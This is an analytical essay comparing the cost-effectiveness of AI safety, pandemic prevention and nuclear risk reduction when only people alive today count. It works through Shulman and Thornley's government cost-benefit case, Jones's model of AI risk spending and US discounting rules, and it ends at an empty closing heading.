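# AI safety or pandemic prevention: which comes first if only people alive today count?

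## What does it mean to rank causes by what they do for people alive today?

AI safety, pandemic prevention and nuclear risk reduction all aim to reduce the risk of catastrophes that could kill a large part of humanity. Governments, foundations and donors cannot fund all of this work, so they have to decide what comes first. Many people who have compared the three rank AI safety highest, usually out of concern for future generations. They think AI is the most likely cause of human extinction, which would kill everyone alive and also prevent every later generation from existing. This reasoning belongs to longtermism, the view that we owe far more to future generations than we now give them.

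Present-generation accounting counts only benefits and harms to people alive when the decision is made. Governments do roughly this in cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money. It is not obvious whether AI safety still comes first on that basis, and some arithmetic shows why.

Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use an estimate of 10²⁴ expected future lives (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. About 8 billion people are alive now, so the longtermist multiplier, meaning the extra weight an extinction receives beyond the deaths it causes, is around 125 trillion. Cutting the chance of extinction by one part in 125 trillion would then be worth as much as saving 8 billion people one at a time by ordinary medicine. With a multiplier near that size, almost any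 difference in extinction risk decides how the three causes rank.

Alexandrie and Eden start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of no catastrophe, one that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. With 8 billion people alive, the second would kill 7.92 billion and the third would kill another 80 million. If only people alive today count, those last 80 million deaths are a small part of the total loss. An AI disaster, an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war could each kill billions, so a huge death toll is not enough to rank any of them first. The order depends on how likely each is, how many people it would kill, when it would come, and how far a given sum of money would change the odds.

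There are practical reasons to rank causes this way. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley point out that many people reject the premise that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. They add that a government that accepted this premise would have to impose extreme costs on living citizens for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not tolerate. Their own argument, that much catastrophe prevention passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, does not depend on that premise.

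### What each cause includes

Shulman and Thornley also list measures a government could fund. For AI safety, they list alignment research (getting very powerful systems to do what people intend), interpretability research (understanding what happens inside neural networks), and work on the rules and institutions that govern AI development. For pandemics, they list protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most worrying virus families, safer laboratories, a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, and monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens. For nuclear weapons, they suggest arms control treaties, more capacity for international inspections, and taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert.

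The causes overlap. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear command systems is on the nuclear list, but it could just as well be on the AI list. Anyone adding up the benefits has to count such a measure under only one cause.

### Deaths, life-years and money

To compare lives with costs, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is not the price of any particular person. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one death would be prevented. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) currently uses that $14.2 million figure, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Much of the evidence behind such figures comes from markets. Sunstein, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, traces an older Environmental Protection Agency figure of $6.1 million mostly to studies of what workers and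 consumers receive for taking on deadly risks.

The value of a statistical life helps decide whether any of this work is worth its cost. It does little to rank the three causes, because preventing a death is valued the same whichever catastrophe would have caused it, unless an agency sets a higher value for especially unpleasant deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency has recommended doing so for cancer, and Shulman and Thornley think the same reasoning covers nuclear winter and engineered pandemics.

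Some analysts count life-years lost instead of deaths. A million deaths among people with ten years left is a loss of 10 million life-years, compared with 50 million if the victims are young adults with fifty years left. The choice matters most for pandemics, since some diseases kill mainly the old and others, like the 1918 flu, also kill many young people. For an event that kills everyone, Lewis, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, subtracted a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5 to get 32.5 lost years per person, or 247 billion for the 7.6 billion people then alive. Lewis calls this calculation very naive. It underestimates the loss in one respect, because people who have reached 38 can expect to live past the average for newborns.

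Discounting means counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. At 2% a year, a benefit worth $1 million in thirty years counts as about $552,000 today. At 3% it counts as $412,000, and at 7% as $131,000. A high rate therefore favours work against dangers that are likely to arrive sooner.

The Biden administration's 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the US federal guidance on analysing regulations, set a single discount rate of 2%. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the Trump administration then restored the 2003 version, with its rates of 3% and 7%. The budget director also revoked the 2023 guidelines for federal programmes and brought back those of 1992 (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

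Finally, a funder needs to compare causes by marginal cost-effectiveness, which is what the next dollar achieves given what others already spend, rather than by average cost-effectiveness. Say an agency has spent $1 billion on laboratory safety and prevented 10,000 expected deaths, an average of $100,000 per death. It bought the cheap and obvious measures first, so its most recent $100 million prevented only 100 deaths, at $1 million each. A donor who adds money now should expect to spend about $1 million per death prevented. If more money for another cause would prevent deaths at $300,000 each, the donor should fund that cause, even if its average is worse.

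### Whose deaths count

"People alive today" sounds clear enough, but writers on this subject often run together three different groups.

Present-generation accounting uses the strict reading, *everyone alive now*. Lewis points out that this shortens the time horizon. Money that reduces risk ten years from now does less good by this standard than money that reduces the same risk this year, because some of today's people will have died by then and people born since do not count.

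A broader view counts *everyone who will be alive when the catastrophe strikes*. Lewis's example is a bomb with a timer set for a thousand years, which harms the people it eventually kills even though none of them exists yet. On this view, an extinction a century from now counts for everyone it kills, but not for the descendants they would have had. If only people alive today count, the same extinction counts for almost nothing, because hardly any of them would still be alive. Both are person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. But they can disagree about whether a danger expected late in the century deserves money now.

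A national government usually counts only its own citizens. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, in a world of fewer than 9 billion, and they assume that everyone runs an equal risk. On that assumption, at least 183 million of 330 million Americans would die. An American calculation leaves out the other 4.8 billion deaths, so the case for spending looks more than 25 times weaker than it would if everyone counted. The causes stay in the same order, but only because the risk is assumed to be equal. A nuclear war between two distant countries would rank lower on an American list than on one that counts everyone.

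National cost-benefit analysis also does not count only people alive today, because it includes citizens who will be born before the benefits arrive. Over short periods, this makes only a modest difference. Shulman and Thornley estimate that if the world avoided a global catastrophe in 2035, Americans already alive in 2025 would receive about four fifths of the years of life saved in the United States.

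### The formula

With everyone alive now as the group that counts, a single formula covers all three causes:

Expected present deaths prevented per dollar = Σ (Δpₛ × Dₛ) ÷ C

Here *s* is a level of severity, such as "kills 400 million" or "kills everyone". Δpₛ is how much the work lowers the probability of a catastrophe of that severity, and Dₛ is the number of people alive today whom such a catastrophe would kill. C is the cost in dollars, and Σ means the sum over all levels. The number of levels is a matter of judgement. Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker, has published a discussion that uses just two, one with hundreds of millions of deaths and one with extinction.

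Two invented programmes show how the formula behaves. Each costs $1 billion, and the world holds 8 billion people.

| Programme | Cut in chance of extinction | Cut in chance of 400 million deaths | Expected present deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 percentage points | none | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| B | 0.0001 percentage points | 0.03 percentage points | 128,000 | about $7,800 |

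Programme B does better for people alive today, although it removes only a tenth as much extinction risk as Programme A. If we also count future people by putting a large longtermist multiplier on extinction, A does better by close to ten to one.

The formula also gives odd-looking results for some projects that longtermists favour. For a longtermist, a refuge that would keep 10,000 people alive through a disaster that kills everyone else might save the entire future. In the formula, the refuge moves probability from a level with 8 billion deaths to one with 10,000 fewer. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, that prevents 100 expected deaths. Shulman and Thornley include refuges in what they call pure longtermist goods, which help humanity's long-run prospects but do little for people alive now.

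This quantity is easily confused with scale, which is the probability of each catastrophe multiplied by its deaths. Scale leaves out cost and what anyone can do about the danger, so a cause can rank first on scale but lower on deaths prevented per dollar. Dₛ is also smaller for later catastrophes, because fewer of the people alive today will still be living by then.

### From Posner to the 2022 debate

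The American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to the end of the world in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. The method starts by converting a risk into an average annual loss. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006) treats a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century as 2,500 deaths a year and weighs those deaths against the yearly cost of warnings and evacuation.

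Posner's book puts the cost of extinction by asteroid at $600 trillion. *The Big One*, a review by Parson (2007), explains that Posner counted 6 billion deaths, doubled that number to account for the future lives that extinction would prevent, and valued each life at $50,000. Dropping this longtermist multiplier of two would only halve the figure. That change is trivial compared with the effect of the $50,000 value, which Posner had drastically reduced for very improbable risks. Parson found none of the arguments for that reduction persuasive.

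Posner then divided current spending by the size of the loss to find the probability at which that spending would be about right. If the real probability looked much higher, society should spend more. Parson objected that this compares total spending with total expected loss, when it should compare the cost of each additional measure with the harm that measure would prevent. Society should spend nothing on preventing a dreadful risk that no available measure can reduce, and it may need to spend far less than the expected damage on a risk that is cheap to eliminate. The objection is strong and applies to any ranking of causes by scale alone. The book hardly discussed AI, and Posner set superintelligent machines aside as a threat that was still decades of science away.

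Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) also estimated the cost-effectiveness of asteroid defence, but counted the value of all future human lives. Shulman and Thornley object to advocates making this kind of estimate on longtermist assumptions and then asking a government to apply its ordinary spending threshold to the result.

The question came up again in 2022, when effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, were debating how to present their concern with existential catastrophe. The term means human extinction or another event that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. In the blog post *Post 45*, AI safety researcher Nanda (2022) argued that the philosophy behind this concern was an unnecessary distraction. It was enough to believe that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime, or that biological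 risks have at least a 0.1% chance. With 8 billion people alive, those probabilities amount to 80 million and 8 million expected deaths. These figures indicate the scale of the risks but don't show how much of either risk a dollar can remove. Nanda also cared less than a longtermist would about whether a disaster killed everybody or nearly everybody.

Two months later Alexander (2022), in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, argued that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would rarely disagree in practice. To show a case where they would, Alexander contrived a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives, and only a longtermist has a reason to prefer the chance of preventing the war. Alexander doubted that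 anyone would ever face such a choice.

The forecaster Eli Lifland was not convinced, and in August estimated rough costs per life for the main options. Lifland concluded that without counting future people, the case for strongly favouring existential risk was no longer clear, because it depended on disputed guesses about how much the work achieves. MacAskill's reply to Alexander in the comments was another point about margins. He thought any agreement between the two camps was fragile and could break down as more money went into preventing existential catastrophes. Most of the 2022 argument, though, compared existential risk as a whole with global poverty or animal welfare, and paid much less attention to how AI, pandemics and nuclear war ranked against each other.

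## How does the government cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes work?

Shulman and Thornley used the kind of cost-benefit analysis a government department would use. They put a monetary value on the American deaths that a ten-year US programme covering AI, pandemics and nuclear war would prevent, and found that this benefit exceeded the programme's cost. But they calculated a single benefit for all three causes together, so their result does not rank them. Their footnotes give enough detail to split the programme by cause and see what each part would have to achieve.

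### From a century of risk to a sum of money

Shulman and Thornley take their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. For nuclear war, they use his 5% estimate for a full-scale war, including wars from which humanity would recover. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one over the century. That is equivalent to 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

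They assume that each of these disasters would reach their threshold of 5 billion deaths, so an American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if one happened. This puts an American's risk of dying in such a disaster over the coming decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Neither the 17% nor the 1.85% enters the money calculation. They only help to make its central assumption believable, which is that $400 billion spent over ten years would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is multiplication:

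1. Five ninths of 0.1 points is about 0.055 points, so each American's risk of death falls by that much.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million per death, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.
5. The four fifths that goes to Americans already alive in 2025 is worth $517 billion.

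So each dollar returns about $1.60, or $1.30 if only Americans alive today count. Shulman and Thornley deliberately made several assumptions unfavorable to the spending. They used the lowest value per death and the highest discount rate, and assumed that the government pays the whole cost on the first day and gets all the benefit at the end of the tenth year. They think a 0.5-point cut in risk is a better estimate than 0.1. With that larger cut, a value of $11.8 million per death and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The larger cut multiplies the benefit by five, and the other two changes together multiply it by about two and a half.

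Shulman and Thornley also ran the calculation in life-years, with a much less favourable result. Health economists often judge treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life-year, meaning a year of life in full health. At $100,000 per year of life, and with the harsh assumptions otherwise unchanged, the programme is worth about $412 billion, just over its $400 billion cost. Without the fifth of the benefit that goes to people not yet born, it is worth about $330 billion, which is less than it costs. Shulman and Thornley regard $100,000 as too low, because it is roughly a $50,000 threshold from the mid-1990s adjusted for inflation and growth, and they see no good justification for the original number. Still, if the cut in risk is only 0.1 points, the case for people alive today is less secure than the headline ratio suggests.

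However, all of these calculations count only American lives. A 0.1-point cut in risk would prevent at least 5 million expected deaths worldwide, at $80,000 each, compared with $2.2 million for each American death. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme with the same effect on risk, which would cost too much for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

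### What each cause would have to achieve

The $400 billion is rounded up from the itemised costs in Shulman and Thornley's footnote, which total $319.6 billion. About $300 billion of that is for biosecurity. This includes $176.4 billion for ten years of spending at the level of the Biden administration's 2023 pandemic budget request, and $122.4 billion to build and run a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network to monitor waterways and wastewater across the country for new pathogens. The Biological Weapons Convention would get $0.8 billion. AI safety and nuclear risk reduction would each get up to $10 billion, or about 3% of the total.

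A single benefit figure for this bundle is compatible with any ranking of the three. If the AI work cut the risk by 0.07 points and everything else achieved nothing, the benefit would be about $452 billion. The programme would still pass the cost-benefit test, even though nearly all the money had been wasted. It would also pass if the biosecurity measures did all the good.

We can, however, work out how much each part must reduce the risk to cover its own cost. We calculated the figures below, which don't appear in the original. We kept the harsh assumptions of $7 million per death and 7% discounting, under which cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth $64.6 billion to all Americans and $51.7 billion to those alive today. The percentages in brackets give each reduction as a share of the risk that Ord's estimates imply for the decade, which is 1.05% for AI, 0.51% for nuclear war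 and 0.30% for engineered pandemics.

| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years | Break-even cut in risk, all Americans | Break-even cut in risk, Americans alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $10 billion | 0.0015 points (0.15%) | 0.0019 points (0.18%) |
| Nuclear risk reduction | $10 billion | 0.0015 points (0.3%) | 0.0019 points (0.38%) |
| Biosecurity | $299.6 billion | 0.046 points (15%) | 0.058 points (19%) |

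The AI work has to remove less than 1/600 of the danger it addresses, while the biosecurity work has to remove about 1/7. This counts in favour of AI safety, and only a large error would erase the advantage. If the true risk from AI were 0.1% per century, a hundred times smaller than Ord thinks, the AI work would need to remove about 15% of it, the same share as the biosecurity work.

But a low required reduction doesn't show how much a programme would actually reduce the risk. Ten billion dollars of AI research might cut the risk by fifty times the required amount or not at all, and the table would look the same. The required reduction for biosecurity is also probably too high. Ord's 3% covers only pandemics that destroy humanity's long-term prospects, and Shulman and Thornley say the chance of one killing 5 billion people must be higher. If that chance were 6% per century, the required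 reduction would fall from 15% to 7.5%.

Another problem with comparing a $10 billion programme to a $300 billion one is that the first few billion dollars for biosecurity would presumably go to the best measures, and later measures would add less because they overlap with earlier ones. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with a made-up case in which there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability and an observatory would halve the second, so either one alone would cut the risk by half a percentage point. Adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point. An agency with $10 billion to spend would want to compare AI safety with the best $10 billion of biosecurity, but the footnote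 doesn't contain the numbers for that.

The paper comes closest to ranking the causes when it discusses nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance of one causing an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Partly for this reason, the paper argues, a government following cost-benefit analysis would likely give nuclear work a higher priority than a longtermist government would. With the same total budget, the longtermist government would probably move some money from nuclear work to AI and pandemics. The paper doesn't say how nuclear work would rank against the other two.

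### Pandemics the size of COVID-19

The analysis so far covers only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. In another footnote, Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures are worth their cost even if they make pandemics like COVID-19 less likely but do nothing about these extreme events.

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another pandemic like it by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, compared with about $30 billion a year for the biosecurity measures. Pandemics this bad have come roughly once a century, which suggests an annual risk of 1%, so a 0.2-point cut means preventing one in five of them. Shulman and Thornley think this "seems easily achievable".

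This changes the comparison, because the case for pandemic work can start from a disaster that has already happened, with costs economists have estimated, rather than from a guess about an unprecedented one. AI has no similar starting point, and Shulman and Thornley call its risk estimates the most speculative of the three. A finance minister who didn't believe the 10% figure, or any forecast of extinction, could still fund the pandemic measures.

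The margin is thin, though. At $30 billion a year, the measures have to prevent about 19% of COVID-sized pandemics to break even, and Shulman and Thornley give no evidence that the measures would. In Shulman and Thornley's favor, Cutler and Summers worked from a projection of 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total has since passed 1.2 million. The same measures would work against both COVID-sized pandemics and ones that kill 5 billion people. If they cut the odds of each by 10%, the reduction in COVID-sized pandemics would be worth $16 billion a year, or about $112 billion over the decade after discounting at 7%. The reduction in the larger pandemics would add about $196 billion, and together these would just cover the cost.

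The argument is much weaker if we count deaths instead of dollars. At $7 million each, 625,000 deaths account for only $4.4 trillion of the $16 trillion, so most of the total must be other losses. Preventing one in five pandemics that each kill 1.2 million Americans saves an expected 2,400 American lives a year. At $30 billion a year, that costs $12.5 million per life, nearly six times the cost per American life for the whole $400 billion programme. Preventing COVID-sized pandemics may be an excellent investment for the US Treasury, but it does little to raise pandemic work in a ranking by deaths prevented per dollar.

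### How far to trust the assumptions

The case depends mostly on the 0.1-point cut, which Shulman and Thornley do not derive from evidence about particular measures. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, differing only in the things we are uncertain about, and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This clarifies what a 0.1-point cut means but gives no reason to believe the programme would achieve it. They admit that a full defence would need more detail than they had room for.

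On the harsh assumptions, the $400 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or by 0.077 points if only Americans alive today count. So if the true cut were a quarter smaller than assumed, the programme would fail the cost-benefit test for people alive today. Valuing each death at $11.8 million and discounting at 3% lowers the break-even cut for the same group to about 0.031 points.

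The case also depends on how much risk there is to remove. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about 5% of a 1.85% risk, but it would be a fifth of the risk if the total this decade were only 0.5%. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous years for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away, and that most nuclear risk may depend on technologies that don't exist yet. They think better preparation in later decades partly makes up for this. They also note that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

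The assumption that everyone faces an equal risk of death is easier to correct. In a war between the United States and Russia, many of the warheads would land on American cities, so Americans would probably die at a higher rate than people in distant countries. If 90% of Americans died, rather than the 56% that Shulman and Thornley assume, the break-even cut for nuclear work would fall from 0.0015 points to just under 0.001. This correction matters only for a national count, because a worldwide count would include the same 5 billion deaths wherever they happened.

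The correction for AI goes the other way, because Shulman and Thornley count all of Ord's 10% estimate of existential catastrophe as events with at least 5 billion deaths. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future without most people dying. If half of these catastrophes left most people alive, AI work would have to remove 0.3% of the risk to pass the test, instead of 0.15%. With both corrections, nuclear work would need the smaller relative reduction, at about 0.2%. Both causes still pass easily, but their order depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook in a cost-benefit calculation.

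### What living citizens would pay for future people

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out partly because they think the usual longtermist argument asks too much of people alive today. Ord disagreed, replying that many moral views treat it as especially bad for a generation to be the one that ends humanity, and that these views don't depend on counting trillions of future lives. Some people feel an obligation to the past. They see humanity as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, an idea associated with the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, and they don't want to break a chain of 10,000 generations.

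Ord also argued that caring equally about people in every century doesn't require unlimited sacrifice. Many people believe that everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace but still think there are limits to what a government may demand of its citizens. Ord's own proposals were moderate. The world was spending less than a thousandth of a percent of its annual output on existential risk, and Ord suggested raising that at least a hundredfold, with perhaps 1% as a long-term goal. For comparison, $400 billion is about 2% of one year's American output, or 0.2% a year spread over the decade.

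"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" accepts that some longtermist arguments don't demand too much sacrifice, but raises the concern that a government can't use them to set a budget. An official who feels a duty to 10,000 generations still has to decide how much a measure must reduce the risk, per billion dollars, to be worth funding. I think both sides are right because they are answering different questions. Ord shows that a longtermist can be reasonable about sacrifice, and the paper addresses how a government can decide what to spend.

 

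Shulman and Thornley get that number from what they call altruistic willingness to pay, which is what living citizens would give up to see their moral commitments upheld. They take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2017 that cost-benefit analysis should include such payments. (Eric Posner is not the Richard Posner who wrote *Catastrophe*.) The US Department of Justice set one precedent when it assessed rules on disabled access. It considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do, and concluded that even a few pennies each would be enough to justify the rules.

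One objection is that people who care about others consider the costs to those people as well as the benefits, so the two should cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for what we fund today, so they bear no cost to cancel their benefit. Another objection is that moral causes are a matter for charities. They reply that many people will contribute only if they know that others are contributing too, which a government can guarantee.

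If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on goods that mainly help future people, such as refuges. Over a decade that is $16.5 billion, more than the entire AI part of the programme. The public might support this spending. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose future life would be much better than today's.

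This answers much of Ord's objection, because it can count a citizen's sense of duty to past or future generations. It could also favour AI safety, if citizens chose to spend the money on preventing whatever they thought most likely to cause extinction. But it adds nothing to a count of deaths among people alive today, because it measures what citizens would pay for their values, even if the spending makes nobody alive safer.

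### The American rules in late 2026

The discount rates that Shulman and Thornley took from federal guidance were superseded and later reinstated. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 set a default rate of 2%, which fell gradually to 1.1% for effects in the years 2164 to 2172, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. That version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules only from January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump ordered its revocation on 31 January 2025, in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reinstated the 2003 version in February.

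The 2003 version still appears to be in force. EDGI reports that experts have questioned whether the revocation complied with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. Cordes (2026) argues for another revision in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, drawing on comments submitted as a peer reviewer of the 2023 draft.

The benefit of the $400 billion programme exceeds its cost at all three discount rates. If each death prevented is valued at $7 million and the programme cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit is $646 billion at 7%, $945 billion at 3% and $1.04 trillion at 2%. The new discount rates that OMB (2026) published in March are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, not for regulatory analysis or cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

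The value of a statistical life has risen since Shulman and Thornley wrote. At the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million, the same programme would be worth about $1.31 trillion after discounting at 7%, although inflation will have raised its costs too. Agencies set their own values, and some have tried varying them by age. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has withdrawn guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult figure (Federal Register, 2026). A higher value for children would have favoured work against diseases that kill the young.

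Passing a cost-benefit test doesn't oblige the government to spend anything. The White House has required formal cost-benefit analysis for most economically significant regulations since the early 1980s (Leiserson 2026, *Reforming regulation*), but most of the catastrophe programme is public spending, which Congress would have to approve. Shulman and Thornley are asking the government to apply a familiar method where it has seldom used it.

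In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). The agency said the estimates were too uncertain, ABC News (2026) reported, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) rejected this reasoning, noting that regulatory analysis has always involved uncertainty.

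Researchers have far better evidence about deaths from air pollution than about deaths from AI. If uncertainty justifies leaving out the pollution deaths, a department could hardly include the AI deaths. A government that applied the EPA's standard to catastrophes would have to discard the AI and nuclear estimates long before the estimate for COVID-sized pandemics.

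## How much would the same method spend on AI risk alone?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones's central estimate is that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for about ten years on AI risk alone. He uses a value per life similar to Shulman and Thornley's and gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley asked whether the benefits of a $400 billion budget would exceed its cost, whereas Jones looked for the budget at which further spending stops being worthwhile.

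That figure is too high, because the calculation appears to mix two units of time. With matching units, the best budget in Jones's central case is zero. The model is still useful because we can apply the same formula to pandemics and see what either kind of work must achieve to justify very large sums.

### How the model works

One person stands in for the whole population. This person divides their income between consumption and spending that makes an AI catastrophe less likely. The catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of a risky period, and it kills everyone. Jones looks for the level of spending, *x*, that makes this total as large as possible:

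u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Income is *y*, consumption is *c*, and u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending *x* rises. *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life after the risky period, and β discounts it by about 1% a year. At the best budget, the last dollar spent on safety adds as much value as it would have added if spent on consumption.

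The person cares only about their own survival, so a 1% chance that everyone dies is as bad for them as a disease certain to kill a random 1% of people. The same model can therefore handle both AI and pandemics.

Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk, and that each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the removable risk that is left. Five quantities then determine the answer.

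| Quantity | Meaning | Central value | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk (δ₀) | Chance of extinction in the risky period if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Removable share (φ) | Part of that risk that unlimited spending would remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Effectiveness (ξ) | Part of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of life | Value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
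| Length of the risky period (T) | Years until the catastrophe either happens or doesn't | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The 180 comes from dividing a $10 million value of life by average American consumption of about $56,000 a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left after the risky period, so Jones scales the value down. With discounting, the value is about 120 years of consumption.

The 1% risk is cautious compared with the median answer in surveys of AI researchers, which is at least 5%. The two values for how much spending reduces the risk are guesses. Together they mean that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, according to Jones's slides from August 2025.

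### What Jones found

In the central case, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the best budget to 8.3%, and doubling it raises the budget to 23.2%. If only a fifth of the risk can be removed, the budget is 5.9%. Jones also gave some weight to one future generation the size of today's population, which raised the budget from 15.8% to 29.5%.

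He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the five quantities at random from the ranges in the table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, zero in 33.1%, and between zero and 1% in the remaining 1.8%.

One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. By comparison, the whole world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI, according to an estimate cited in *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted by DT Next. The final version of Jones's paper is a chapter in Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026), *The Economics of Transformative AI*. In the chapter's abstract, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

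### When the best budget is zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar isn't worth giving up. Jones reduces this to a short condition. The best budget is zero if

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Willingness to pay (WTP) is what the person would give up to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP, which the model treats as equal to consumption. In the central case, WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6. Multiplying this by an effectiveness of 0.5 and a period of 10 years gives 3, well above the threshold.

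Cutting either the removable share or the effectiveness to a fifth of its central value would lower the score to 0.6, and the best budget would be zero. An initial risk of 0.1% would also make the best budget zero, with a score of 0.3. So the third of simulations in which the best budget was zero mostly had a low risk, or one that spending could do little to reduce.

ξ × T is an approximation. The exact expression replaces it with −T × ln(1 − ξ), where ln is the natural logarithm. With the central values this is 6.9 instead of 5, and the score for AI rises from 3 to about 4.2.

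### Pandemics in the same formula

Jones mentions that the framework could be applied to other existential risks but doesn't apply it to them, so the pandemic figures below are our own. We used a risk of 0.3% per decade, implied by Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, and kept Jones's other values. Ord's estimate for AI implies about 1% per decade, the same as Jones's central value, so the risk figures for both causes are consistent with Ord's estimates.

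| Case | Score with Jones's approximation | Score with the exact expression |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 1% risk | 3.00 | 4.16 |
| Engineered pandemics, 0.3% risk | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| The same, plus pandemics like COVID-19 | 0.99 | 1.37 |
| The same as row two, plus a 4% chance of a pandemic that kills 5% of people | 1.50 | 2.08 |
| Engineered pandemics, 80% removable and 80% effectiveness | 2.30 | 4.64 |

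Engineered pandemics alone fall just below the threshold with the approximation and just above it with the exact expression. A score of 1.25 would justify spending between 2% and 3% of GDP every year, while a score of 0.9 would justify no spending. Because the model is this sensitive, we can't use it to decide whether to fund pandemic work.

Pandemics the size of COVID-19 barely change the result. If one comes every hundred years and kills 0.3% of people, it adds 0.03 percentage points to a person's risk of death over a decade. The formula also overstates their effect, because it assumes every victim had an average number of years left, and most people who died of COVID-19 were old. A less frequent but much deadlier pandemic, as in the fourth row, changes the result more.

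The ranking depends most on how much of each risk money can remove. In the last row, we assume that 80% of pandemic risk is removable and that spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of that. With the exact expression, pandemics then score above AI, even though the risk is less than a third as large. We chose the 80% figures only as an illustration, but there is some reason to expect higher values for pandemics than for AI. Vaccines, protective equipment and disease surveillance have already worked against natural outbreaks, while nobody has yet tested a safety method on an AI system able to kill everyone.

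### Why the budgets are too high

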